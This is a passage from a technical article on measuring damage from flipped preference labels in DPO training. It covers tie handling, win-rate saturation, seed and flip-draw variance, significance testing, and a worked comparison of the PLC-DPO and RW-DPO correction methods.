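The formula also can't explain why the win rate fell below half when the labels were pure noise, since it gives exactly 50% in that case. Training on random labels may have damaged the policy, but part of the shortfall could instead come from how Gao and colleagues counted wins. Their win-rate formula requires the policy's gold score to be strictly higher than the starting model's, so a tie counts as a loss. If 4% of the responses were identical to the starting model's, two equally good policies would each win 48% of the time.

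Luo and colleagues' results offer a check because their win rates lie between 34.5 and 50%, where the Φ curve is nearly straight. Inverting Φ turns these win rates into losses of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.19 for the three steps. If the losses had stayed steady, the win rate at 30% flips would have been about 38%. Curvature can't account for the extra fall of 3 or 4 points, so either the damage speeds up between 20 and 30% flips or chance made the last win rate low.

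### Ties

Judges differ in how often they produce ties. A reward model gives each response a precise score, so it rarely produces a tie unless the two texts are the same. Qu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 judge each pair in both orders and counted a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed or the judge gave no valid answer.

They reported the raw share of wins, in which a tie adds nothing, and also a win-score:

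win-score = 1 + (wins − losses)/total

The win-score runs from 0 to 2, with 1 for an even contest. Halving it gives the win rate, with ties counted as half a win. A score of 1.24 therefore corresponds to a win rate of 62%, although it may look like a 24% improvement.

The number of ties can be calculated from the two measures together. The results below compare their method with ordinary DPO trained on the same noisy labels, using 800 HH-RLHF prompts.

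| Flip rate | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate, ties as losses | Win rate, ties as half | Win rate, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 521 | 117 | 162 | 65.1% | 72.4% | 76.3% |
| 30% | 592 | 102 | 106 | 74.0% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| 40% | 325 | 342 | 133 | 40.6% | 62.0% | 71.0% |

When label flips rose from 30% to 40%, the method's win rate fell by 33 points if ties count as losses, by 18 if they count as half, and by 14 if the researcher drops them. At 40% flips, the method won only 40.6% of comparisons, but that was more than twice as many as it lost. Ties had more than tripled, probably because the two policies wrote more similar answers when the labels carried little information.

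The choice of rule can even reverse a trend. Qu and colleagues also tested cDPO, a variant that softens the labels to allow for errors. On TL;DR, as the flip rate rose from 20 to 40%, cDPO's raw win rate fell from 14.1 to 11.0%, but its win-score rose from 0.78 to 0.85 because its losses fell by more than its wins. Ties rose from 50 to 63% of the prompts.

The treatment of ties matters in any study that uses the starting model for comparison. Noise weakens preferences, so a policy trained on noisier labels usually stays closer to the starting model and may repeat more of its answers. Counting those ties as losses adds to the apparent damage. Counting them as half pulls the win rate toward 50%. Dropping them limits the win rate to prompts where the two models' answers differ, and that set changes with the flip rate. Counting ties as half is the best default because it treats the two models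 alike, but researchers should also publish the numbers of wins, losses and ties so that readers can apply another rule.

Prompts that allow little variation in responses also produce ties. Guo and colleagues give the example "Are you an AI assistant?", to which a model's responses barely differ. Adding many such prompts to a test set hides damage to a policy.

### Win rates near 0 or 100%

Extreme win rates can hide large differences in quality. A lead of 3 gives a win rate of 99.87% and a lead of 4 gives 99.997%, so the two policies would look the same on a few hundred prompts. Noise could therefore remove a quarter of the larger lead without visibly changing the win rate.

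*AlpacaFarm* avoided the problem by choosing a comparison model that performed about as well as the policies it tested, but such a choice goes out of date. A frontier model would beat a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on nearly every prompt, whatever labels the policy had learned from. A benchmark with a strong fixed comparison model therefore suits large policies better than the small ones common in label-noise experiments.

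An imperfect judge makes the flat part of the curve harder to spot. A judge that is right 80% of the time can't report a win rate above 80%, however good the policy is. A reported 78% corresponds to a true win rate of about 97%, a lead of 1.8 rather than the 0.8 calculated from the raw figure.

### Comparison models trained for a different length of time

A clean-label policy is a fair comparison only if it had the same amount of training. In the invented training curves from the discussion of training length, the clean-label policy had gained 0.8 and the noisy-label policy 0.6 at 500 steps, and they had gained 1.2 and 1.0 at 2,000 steps. If the spread of differences is 1, the noisy-label policy wins 42% of comparisons at either point. But the noisy-label policy at 2,000 steps wins 58% against the clean-label policy saved at 500, which makes the flipped labels seem to have helped.

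Such a mismatch can happen by accident, for example when researchers reuse a published clean-label model or when a new method makes extra passes through the data. Luo et al. and Cho et al. gave every method the same training budget, which removes this error. But an equal budget doesn't show whether the clean-label policy had finished improving, so a method that learns faster could still appear to resist noise.

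### Win rates that do not chain

When policies are compared by win rate, A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C, even with a perfect judge. Suppose three policies answer three equally common kinds of prompt with the following quality.

| | Prompt type 1 | Prompt type 2 | Prompt type 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Policy B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Policy C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

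A beats B on types 1 and 3, B beats C on types 1 and 2, and C beats A on types 2 and 3. Each wins 67% of the time against one of the others, although all three have the same average quality.

A full cycle like this is probably rare between policies from one label-noise experiment, but a milder failure is easy to produce. Suppose the clean-label policy beats the starting model by 1.0 on average with a spread of 1.0, and the noisy-label policy beats it by 0.8 with a spread of 0.6, because its gains are more even. Dividing each lead by its spread and applying Φ gives win rates against the starting model of 84% for the clean-label policy and 91% for the noisy-label one. These win rates make the noise look helpful, but in a direct comparison with a spread of 0.8, the clean-label policy wins 60% of the time.

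Most published damage figures rest on a single comparison model, so readers have no way to tell whether this has happened.

### Better ways to report damage

Using several comparison models is the most informative change. The clean-label policy should come first because the win rate against it measures the damage directly. The win rate against the starting model shows whether any benefit of preference training is left, and an outside model of similar ability lets others compare their own results. The extra work is modest, since each policy needs to generate its responses only once.

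With three or more models, researchers can also check whether one score per model accounts for all the pairwise win rates. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a win are the difference between two scores, so subtracting two policies' log-odds against the same opponent gives the log-odds between them. In the example above, the log-odds of beating the starting model are 1.67 for the clean-label policy and 2.30 for the noisy-label policy. The difference of 0.63 predicts that the noisy-label policy will win 65% of direct comparisons, but it wins 40%. With a gap that large, one score per policy can't describe the results, and the direct comparison is the one to report.

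Log-odds also straighten the curve. In the attenuation table, the drop in win rate per step grows nearly fivefold, while the drop in log-odds per step shrinks only from 0.91 to 0.64. Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same scale in different units. The rating gap for a win rate w is 400·log₁₀(w/(1 − w)), so a 60% win rate is a gap of 70 points and a 95% win rate a gap of 512. If quality differences are normal, equal steps in quality are not exactly equal on either scale, because log-odds stretch the extremes slightly too much. Inverting Φ would give equal steps in that case, but real differences needn't be normal either.

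Converting a saturated win rate to another scale does not recover the information it has lost. On 80 prompts, one more win raises a policy's estimated lead by 0.03 if its win rate goes from 50 to 51.25%, but by 0.14 if it goes from 95 to 96.25%. At 100%, the log-odds are infinite. Researchers should also correct for judge error before converting win rates.

Average gold reward needs no comparison model, so it avoids ties, saturation and cycles. Its faults differ from those of a win rate, so agreement between the two is reassuring. Cho and colleagues ran a version of this check on 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts and the 80 Vicuna prompts, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The judge scored each response individually and also compared each method's responses with those of ordinary DPO. Both measures put the five methods in the same order on both prompt sets. When the two measures disagree in a label-noise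 experiment, the reason is usually visible in the distribution of score differences across prompts. For example, noise may have reduced the size of the wins but not their number.

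## Seeds, flip draws and test-set size

Repeating a label-noise experiment with the same pairs, judge and comparison model will probably give a different win rate. Part of the difference comes from the evaluation, and a larger test set reduces that part. The rest comes from training, and only training more policies reduces it. An error bar that covers only the test prompts therefore understates the uncertainty.

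### Where the variation comes from

If a researcher reverses 20% of the labels at random, the flips could fall on many different sets of pairs, each of which is called a flip draw. Training adds randomness through the seed, a number that determines the order of the data and the starting values of any new weights. The win rate also depends on which prompts are in the test set and which responses the policy samples. It may also depend on the judge, since a language model can give different verdicts on the same pair.

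| Source of variation | Do more test prompts reduce it? | Do more training runs reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flip draw | No | Yes, if each run has its own flips |
| Seed and data order | No | Yes |
| Test prompts | Yes | No, if every run uses the same prompts |
| Sampled responses | Yes | Yes |
| Judge randomness | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a study trains S policies on each of F flip draws and tests every policy on the same n prompts, with one response per prompt. The variance of the average win rate is roughly

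σ_flip²/F + σ_seed²/(F·S) + σ_prompt²/n + σ_response²/(F·S·n)

where σ_response² also covers judge randomness. As n grows, the prompt and response terms shrink toward zero, but the flip and seed terms stay the same. The formula leaves out judge bias because averaging doesn't reduce it.

### How much a larger test set helps

For a single policy with a win rate near 50%, the combined standard error from sampling prompts and responses is 50/√n points. The last column below adds an assumed standard deviation of 1.5 points between training runs.

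| Test prompts | Standard error from the test set | 95% margin | Standard error including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5.6 | ±11.0 | 5.8 |
| 200 | 3.5 | ±6.9 | 3.8 |
| 500 | 2.2 | ±4.4 | 2.7 |
| 805 | 1.8 | ±3.5 | 2.3 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | ±2.2 | 1.9 |
| 20,000 | 0.4 | ±0.7 | 1.5 |

With 80 prompts, the size of the Vicuna set, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the test set. With 2,000 prompts, more of it comes from training than from the test set. Using ten times as many prompts would then lower the total standard error only from 1.9 to 1.5 points, while two more training runs, tested on the same 2,000 prompts, would lower it to 1.4 or less.

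### Comparing policies on the same prompts

Testing the clean-label and noisy-label policies on the same prompts makes the measured damage more precise. Prompts vary in how easy they are to win against a given comparison model, so an unusually easy test set raises both policies' win rates, and most of that increase cancels out of the difference.

Suppose a clean-label policy and a noisy-label policy each answer 1,000 prompts, with these invented results against the starting model:

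| | Noisy-label policy wins | Noisy-label policy loses |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-label policy wins | 400 | 120 |
| Clean-label policy loses | 80 | 400 |

The win rates are 52% and 48%, so the measured damage is 4 points. If the two policies had answered separate sets of 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the difference would be 2.2 points, and a gap of 4 points could easily be chance. On the same prompts, only the 200 where the results differ affect the gap. If b is the number that only the clean-label policy won and c is the number that only the noisy-label policy won, the standard error is

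√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

or 1.4 points. The gap is now 2.8 standard errors, well past the usual threshold of 1.96.

This calculation needs the verdict on each prompt, which a table of win rates usually doesn't include. Readers can still check whether a gap is plausible. Guo and colleagues trained one model on a tenth of a preference dataset and another on all of it, and called the first model's win rate of 37.0% "significantly higher" than the second's peak of 36.5%. They report that their standard errors are typically 1 to 2%. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, half a point is about four wins. Even if the two models had matched on every other prompt, four differences would all favour the same model one time in eight by chance. The length-controlled win rates, 34.3% and 32.5%, differ by 1.8 points, which is still only about one standard error.

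A paired comparison removes variation between prompts but not between training runs. It can show that one trained policy is better than another on prompts like those in the test set, but not that flipped labels caused the difference, because two policies trained on identical labels with different seeds would also differ.

### Three runs per condition

Suppose a study trains three policies on clean labels and three on noisy labels, and the win rates in each group have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

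1.5 × √(1/3 + 1/3) = 1.22 points

With large samples, a difference of 1.96 standard errors is significant at the 5% level. Six runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the correct multiplier is 2.78, from Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom. With a standard error of 1.22 points, the difference must be at least 2.78 × 1.22 = 3.4 points. Using 1.96 would lower the threshold to 2.4 points and produce too many false findings.

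If the true damage were exactly 3.4 points, the measured gap would reach this threshold only about half the time, since it is as likely to fall below the true damage as above it. The next table gives the number of runs per condition needed for an 80% chance of detecting the damage, with the same standard deviation of 1.5.

| True damage | Runs needed per condition |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 3 |
| 4 points | 4 |
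| 3 points | 6 |
| 2 points | 10 |
| 1 point | 37 |

Few researchers will train the 74 policies needed to detect a one-point effect. With fewer runs, it is better to analyse all the flip rates together. Three runs each at 0, 10, 20 and 30% flips give 12 win rates, and a researcher can fit a straight line through them. The smallest significant fall between 0 and 30% is then 2.6 points, compared with 3.4 using only the six runs at those two rates, mainly because 12 runs give a better estimate of the spread. The gain depends on the decline being roughly straight over that range.

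### Measured variation between training runs

The figure of 1.5 points is an assumption, and measurements of real models vary widely around it.

The largest retraining effect comes from *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026), in which a 36-billion-parameter model was fine-tuned on worked examples to reason in Greek. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the same configuration three times, changing only the seed, and tested each model on the same 1,000 questions with greedy decoding. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They put the sampling error of such a test at ±3.4 points and the training variation at roughly twice that. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the ratio of training variation to sampling error is closer to 2.5.

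The variation between their runs doesn't look like a bell curve. The low-scoring run did badly on logic questions and failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, against 10% and 3% for the others. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suggest that about one run in three may fail in this way. If they are right, a researcher who does one run per condition could easily mistake a failed run for an effect of the data.

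They estimated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90% power would take about 11 seeds per condition. But three runs give only a rough estimate of the true standard deviation, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Using the ends of that interval in the same formula gives a requirement of between 3 and about 400 seeds. The one accuracy effect they considered reliable, a gap of 6.9 points between training recipes, came from comparing 15 separately trained models.

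Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found much less variation in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a study of how to choose which responses to label. To check their evaluation, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on UltraFeedback five times, using different seeds. The standard deviation was 0.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.3 points on the average of four benchmarks. Five more runs with a single seed varied about as much, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.4 points. Fixing the seed didn't make training repeatable, because computations spread over many processors don't always round numbers in the same order.

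Their results were less stable when they replaced DPO with SimPO or IPO, two related methods. The standard deviation on AlpacaEval 2 rose sixfold, to 3.6 points. The DPO policies won only about 11% of comparisons, where the win-rate curve is fairly flat, while the SimPO and IPO policies won 36 to 39%, where it is about twice as steep. The steeper curve explains only a factor of two, so the policies probably also varied more in quality. Both methods improved the model far more than DPO did, which left more room for runs to differ.

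A third study, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), tested nine models of up to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, 20 times each, changing the random seed for sampling but not retraining the models. It reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The upper end is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because the score on 30 independent right-or-wrong answers can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. The variation was still large because the tests were small. AIME'24 has 30 problems and AMC'23 has 40, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 or 2.5 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten evaluation runs. This is good advice for a small test, but evaluating one policy ten times doesn't measure how much a second training run would differ.

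They also found that the same model's score on AIME'24 differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters with different processors. A label-noise study should therefore test its clean-label and noisy-label policies on the same hardware and software.

The results of these studies differ largely because they measured different things:

| | What changed between runs | Test items | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
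| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Seed, in fine-tuning on examples | 1,000 | 4.4 points |
| Melikidze and colleagues, DPO | Seed, in preference training | 805 (AlpacaEval 2) | 0.6 points |
| Melikidze and colleagues, SimPO and IPO | Seed, in preference training | 805 (AlpacaEval 2) | 3.6 points |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | Sampled responses only | 30 to 500 | 5 to 15 points |

A label-noise experiment with DPO most resembles the stable DPO result, but two things could make it less stable. Its win rates are often near 50%, the steepest part of the curve. Flipped labels also weaken the preference signal, so a policy may depend more on chance in a particular run. Coste and colleagues' reward models, for example, varied with the seed. A study should therefore measure its own seed variation, preferably both on clean labels and at the highest flip rate.

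### One corrupted copy of the data

A common design is to flip the labels once, save the result and train every method on it. This makes the comparison between methods fairer, because flips that happen to fall on especially useful pairs affect every method, and most of that effect cancels out of the difference between them.

The luck of the flip draw does not cancel when the study measures policy damage, because the clean-label policy was not trained on the flipped labels. An unlucky draw increases the measured damage, and a lucky one reduces it. Even in a comparison of methods, one method may perform better on that particular set of flips, and researchers can't tell from a single draw whether it has a general advantage.

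In a large dataset, the total number of flips varies little between draws. For the 19,852 pairs that Luo and colleagues used, flipping each label independently with 20% probability would reverse about 19.4% to 20.6% of them in nearly every draw. Which labels are flipped varies much more. If only 50 pairs cover a topic, one draw might reverse 7 of them and another 13, so the policy would learn that topic with 14% or 26% of its labels wrong.

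Flip draws matter more at higher flip rates. Write each label as +1 or −1, so that a flip multiplies it by −1. The multiplier has an average of 1 − 2ε, the attenuation factor, and a standard deviation of √(4ε(1 − ε)). Dividing the standard deviation by the average gives the size of the flip noise relative to the remaining signal:

| Flip rate | Average | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
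| 10% | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.92 | 2.29 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.98 | 4.90 |

Averaging over many pairs reduces this noise at every flip rate, but relative to the signal, it is still more than six times as large at 40% flips as at 10%. How much the noise affects the win rate depends on the model and the training, so measuring the effect requires repeated flip draws.

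Suppose flip draws and seeds each add a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If a study trains three seeds on one corrupted copy, the spread between its runs gives a standard error of about 0.9 points. The true standard error is 1.7, because all three runs share the same flip draw. If each seed has its own flip draw, the true standard error falls to 1.2, and the spread between runs reflects both sources of variation. This requires no extra training. The comparison between methods stays paired as long as every method trains on the same three corrupted copies.

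To separate variation due to seeds from variation due to flip draws, a researcher needs at least two seeds on each of several flip draws. The extra runs are worthwhile mainly for someone who wants to know how much one developer's noisy dataset might differ from another's.

A researcher can also reuse flip draws across flip rates by assigning each pair a random number between 0 and 1 and reversing its label whenever the number is below ε. The labels reversed at 10% are then also reversed at 20% and 30%, so the damage curve has fewer random bumps. Drawing new numbers for each seed ensures that the error bars include the variation caused by which labels are reversed.

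### Picking the best of many results

Even if several methods are equally good, one of them will score highest by chance. Its expected lead over the group's average depends on the number of methods and the standard error of each result. The table assumes a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs and ignores test-set error.

| Equally good methods | Winner's apparent lead, one run each | Winner's apparent lead, three runs each |
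|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 1.6 |

Uneven tuning has the same effect. If a researcher tries ten values of β for a new method and reports the best one, but uses a standard value for ordinary DPO, the new method gains about two points from luck alone.

Melikidze and colleagues provide a possible example. In their main comparison, their two labelling methods raised the average benchmark score by 12.7 and 12.0 points over the starting model. When they repeated the selection of response pairs with five seeds, reusing the same responses and quality scores, the average gains were 11.4 and 10.1 points, each with a standard deviation of 0.6. They don't explain the difference. They chose hyperparameters by performance on the same kind of evaluation, which may explain part of it, but the second method's gap of about three standard deviations suggests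 that the settings also differed. Both methods still beat random selection by a wide margin in both sets of results.

The more comparisons a table contains, the more likely it is that at least one will look significant by chance. A study with two datasets, four flip rates and three measures has 24 cells. If a new method were no better than the old one and the cells were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one cell showed a significant improvement at the usual 5% level. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, prevents this. But with three runs per condition and a standard deviation of 1.5, it would raise the smallest significant difference from 3.4 to 8.7 points. Researchers can avoid the need for this correction by naming one main comparison before they see the results.

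Cells in a results table are rarely independent, and treating them as independent makes consistent results look stronger than they are. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) compared a new training method with SimPO on four starting models and three measures, and the new method scored higher in all 12 cells. Twelve independent coin tosses would all come up heads about once in 4,000 tries. But the three measures for each model assess the same trained policies, so the result is closer to four tosses, which all come up heads one time in 16. On one model, the new method led by only 0.2 to 0.6 points, far less than the standard error of about two points on 805 or 500 prompts. Its leads on the other models reached 7 points, which is better evidence that the method works.

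The most reliable remedy is to retrain the winning method and its main competitor with new seeds and test both on new prompts, so that luck in the original comparison can't carry over.

### How many runs label-noise studies report

Published label-noise studies use between one and ten training runs per setting. Each run trains on one set of labels, so a study can have used at most as many flip draws as runs.

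| Study | Training runs per setting | Largest possible number of flip draws |
|---|---|---|
| Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) | 5 to 10 | 10 |
| Luo and colleagues (2026) | 3 | 3 |
| Wu (2026) | 3 | 3 |
| Cho and colleagues (2026), main results | 1 | 1 |

The actual number of flip draws may be lower, because several runs can share one corrupted copy of the data.

Five to ten runs per condition are enough to establish the steep fall that Gao, Alon and Metzler found above 40% noise. Even with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, five runs per condition would make differences above about 6.4 points significant, and they found drops of 20 to 30 points. Their finding that three kinds of noise were equally harmful is less secure. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, five runs per condition would often miss a true difference of 2 points, and ten would miss it about one time in five.

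The same check applies to the results from Luo and colleagues. With three runs per condition, a difference is significant if it is at least 2.27 times the standard deviation between runs. Their drop of 15.5 points at 30% flips would be significant unless that standard deviation exceeded 6.8 points, which is more than in any of the retraining experiments above. Their drop of 4.1 points at 10% flips would be significant only if the standard deviation were below 1.8 points. In the tests by Melikidze and colleagues, it was that low for DPO but not for SimPO or IPO.

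Their curve also fell 3 or 4 points more between 20 and 30% flips than it would have if quality had declined steadily. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, the standard error of that extra fall is about 1.6 points. The extra fall is about two standard errors, which suggests that the damage accelerates, but three runs at each flip rate are too few to establish it.

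## A worked case: methods reported to beat clean-label training

In two of the 2026 studies, researchers report that training with their method on flipped labels produces a better policy than ordinary DPO on the unflipped ones. Cho and colleagues published PLC-DPO (posterior label correction) in August. Luo and colleagues published RW-DPO (reliability weighting) in October, reusing the earlier study's training recipe and evaluation code. These results do not show that policy damage is negative, because policy damage is defined with the training method held fixed, and the comparison changes both the method and the labels.

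### How the two methods change DPO

Both methods start from d, the score gap that DPO computes between the labelled winner and loser. A negative d means the policy contradicts the label.

PLC-DPO subtracts a running average of d from each pair's value and divides by a running standard deviation, which gives a standardized gap z. It then scores three possibilities for each pair:

- the label is right: log π_c + z/τ
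- the label is reversed: log π_f − z/τ
- the pair is a tie: log π_t − |z|/τ′

The π terms are fixed starting weights, and τ and τ′ control how strongly z affects the scores. PLC-DPO turns the scores into three shares that sum to one. These shares weight the ordinary DPO loss, the DPO loss with the label reversed, and a loss that pulls d toward zero. The first 7% of training is plain DPO, and the correction has more influence on a pair when one share is much larger than the others. Because of the subtraction, a pair can look reversed even when the policy agrees with its label, if it agrees less than usual. In one of Cho and colleagues' tests, "reversed" was the most likely state for 26% of the pairs when only 5% had flipped labels.

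RW-DPO gives each pair a weight w between 0 and 1, the probability that the label matches the true preference. If the policy's scores make the labelled winner better with probability p, the chance of seeing that label is wp + (1 − w)(1 − p). A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of ½ removes the pair's influence, and a weight below ½ reverses the label. A penalty for lowering w keeps it at exactly 1 unless the policy's scores favour the labelled loser by a clear margin. Luo and colleagues divide d by its spread but don't subtract the average, so every pair on which policy and label agree keeps a weight of 1. At the settings they used for the language model, w can't fall below 0.54, so RW-DPO never reversed a label in those runs and only reduced the influence of some pairs.

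### PLC-DPO on 80 prompts

For their main flip-rate test, Cho and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model once at each flip rate. An 8-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, judged its answers to the 80 Vicuna prompts against those of a DPO policy trained for one epoch on clean labels. The table also includes two rival methods and the result without flips, which comes from their main comparison.

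| Win rate against clean-label DPO | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |
| ROPO | 58.8 | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| Dr. DPO | 53.1 | 51.3 | 46.3 | 43.1 | 33.8 |

The margin of error on 80 prompts is about ±11 points, so the variation across flip rates in the PLC-DPO row means little. PLC-DPO's lead over 50% exceeds that margin at every flip rate, though barely at 30% flips. The published table has no row for ordinary DPO trained on the flipped labels, so it doesn't show how much damage the correction prevented.

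Vicuna is also the prompt set where PLC-DPO did best. Without injected flips, the same 1.5-billion-parameter model's win rate ranged from 42.5% to 66.9% across seven prompt sets. It won 52.5% of comparisons on the largest set, which has 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts.

In an appendix, Cho and colleagues trained policies with three methods, using three seeds for each, again without injected flips. They compared every policy with the DPO policy from seed 42.

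| Win rate, mean ± standard deviation | AlpacaEval 2 | UltraFeedback | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.6 ± 2.7 | 46.9 ± 3.1 | 41.3 ± 7.8 |
| ROPO | 58.1 ± 0.9 | 55.8 ± 0.5 | 58.5 ± 2.5 |
| PLC-DPO | 59.4 ± 1.5 | 54.8 ± 1.6 | 66.3 ± 7.0 |

One of the three DPO policies is presumably the reference, which scores 50% against itself. The other two must then have averaged about 37% on Vicuna. The reference was a lucky run, so comparisons with it understate PLC-DPO's lead over a typical DPO policy. On the two larger prompt sets, that lead far exceeds the variation between seeds. The Vicuna figures vary by 7 or 8 points from seed to seed, which is almost the whole range of the PLC-DPO row in the flip-rate table, where each entry comes from a single run.

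### Skywork and Claude as judges

As a check, Cho and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge responses from their 7-billion-parameter policies, which were trained without injected flips. The table shows Claude's verdicts beside Skywork's.

| Win rate against DPO | Skywork | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO, Vicuna | 76.9 | 61.3 |
| ROPO, Vicuna | 71.9 | 55.0 |
| PLC-DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | 61.4 | 56.8 |
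| ROPO, AlpacaEval 2 | 58.9 | 56.5 |

On Vicuna, PLC-DPO's lead over an even split is 26.9 points when Skywork judges and 11.3 when Claude judges the same 80 pairs of responses. (On AlpacaEval 2, Claude judged only 200 of the 805 prompts.) Random errors alone would produce this gap if Skywork were always right and Claude were right 71% of the time, so the gap doesn't prove that Skywork unfairly favours PLC-DPO. But if Claude is the more accurate judge, more than half of the lead Skywork measured is an artefact.

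With Claude as judge, the trained policy won 49 of 80 comparisons on the Vicuna prompts, about two standard errors above half. Pooling both prompt sets gives 162.5 wins in 280, or 58%, 2.7 standard errors above half. The policy therefore keeps some advantage after the change of judge, but the size of that advantage is uncertain by a factor of about two, and the result covers only one trained policy.

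The public evidence on Skywork's models is fairly reassuring. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that the 8-billion-parameter version used here averaged 92.8% on a benchmark of easy, normal and hard pairs. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model for length bias on school mathematics problems. The model picked the correct answer 75.2% of the time when that answer was concise and 67.7% when it was verbose, so it showed no preference for length. An older reward model scored 49.5% and 83.7% respectively, which shows a strong preference for long answers. These results may not carry over to Vicuna's open questions, most of which have no correct answer. Neither Cho and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues report how long their policies' responses were, which would have been an easy check for length bias.

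### RW-DPO on 2,000 prompts

Luo and colleagues also used Skywork as the judge and report results after one and two epochs. All win rates below are against DPO trained on clean labels for two epochs.

| Epochs | Method | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DPO | 37.8 | 33.6 | 30.1 | 26.4 |
| 1 | PLC-DPO | 48.5 | 44.8 | 40.2 | 32.6 |
| 1 | RW-DPO | 48.8 | 46.2 | 40.1 | 31.6 |
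| 2 | DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| 2 | PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| 2 | RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

After two epochs, both corrected methods stay near 54% at every flip rate, while DPO declines steadily. They beat clean-label DPO by 3 to 5 points. With three runs each, those leads are statistically significant at the usual threshold, though barely so for RW-DPO at 30% flips, where its runs varied most.

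After one epoch, every method gets worse as the flip rate rises. From 0 to 30% flips, PLC-DPO loses 16 points, RW-DPO loses 17, and DPO loses 11. The corrected methods beat DPO at every flip rate, but they are no more robust to noise at this stage.

Training length matters more than moderate label noise in these runs. Clean-label DPO scores 37.8% after one epoch, 12 points lower than after two, while flipping 20% of the labels lowers the score by 8 points. The choice of opponent matters just as much. When Luo and colleagues were choosing settings at 20% flips, RW-DPO won 72.7% of comparisons against DPO trained for one epoch. It averages 53.7% against the two-epoch reference at the same flip rate.

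The two studies also differ in how many updates an epoch takes. Luo and colleagues' two epochs over 19,852 pairs took 621 updates. Cho and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback Binarized, which has 61,100 training pairs according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). At the same batch size of 64, one epoch over that dataset takes about 955 updates, about 1.5 times as many as Luo and colleagues' two epochs.

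### Accuracy and win rate move apart

Luo and colleagues also measured how often each two-epoch policy ranked held-out clean pairs correctly. They included cDPO, the variant that softens the labels, and gave it the true flip rate.

| Method | Accuracy, 0% flips | Accuracy, 30% flips | Win rate, 0% flips | Win rate, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 66.7 | 65.3 | 50.0 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | not run | 66.9 | not run | 29.9 |
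| PLC-DPO | 64.0 | 61.0 | 53.8 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 65.1 | 61.2 | 52.8 | 55.1 |

With 30% of labels flipped, cDPO has the highest accuracy and the lowest win rate. The two corrected methods lose 3 to 4 points of accuracy as the flip rate rises, although their win rates hold steady. Judged by accuracy, flipped labels damaged what the corrected policies learned.

According to *Preference learning made easy* (2025), one reason for the divergence is that training can improve a policy's ranking of the given responses while making it more likely to write bad responses that aren't in the data. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy doesn't track the quality of generated responses in their runs.

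The cause is likely simpler for cDPO. Label flips shrink the preference signal, and softening the labels shrinks it further. At 30% flips, the largest score gap that DPO should learn for a clear-cut pair is 0.85, compared with 0.32 for cDPO. The cDPO policy can therefore rank responses correctly while staying close to the starting model, and the starting model loses badly to a policy trained for two epochs.

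The two measures also use different standards. Accuracy is agreement with UltraFeedback's labels, which come from GPT-4 scores, while the win rate depends on Skywork. Cho and colleagues found that Skywork disagrees with 22.9% of those labels on held-out pairs. A policy that shifts from the dataset's preferences toward Skywork's would have lower accuracy but a higher win rate.

### Do the methods find the flipped labels?

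Both groups explain their results by label correction. Cho and colleagues argue that a flipped pair still contains useful information once the method recognises the reversal. With 20% of pairs flipped, PLC-DPO's average "reversed" share was 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on unflipped pairs. The score was higher for a random flipped pair than for a random unflipped one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

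Luo and colleagues knew which labels they had flipped, so they could measure targeting directly. RW-DPO reduced the weight of a flipped pair by 2.4 to 3.2 times as much as that of a clean pair. They suggest that robustness appears only in the second epoch because RW-DPO flags labels using the policy's own score gaps, which are unreliable until the policy has learned something. Between the first and second epochs, the share of flagged pairs that had been flipped rose from 17–42% to 24–50%, depending on the flip rate.

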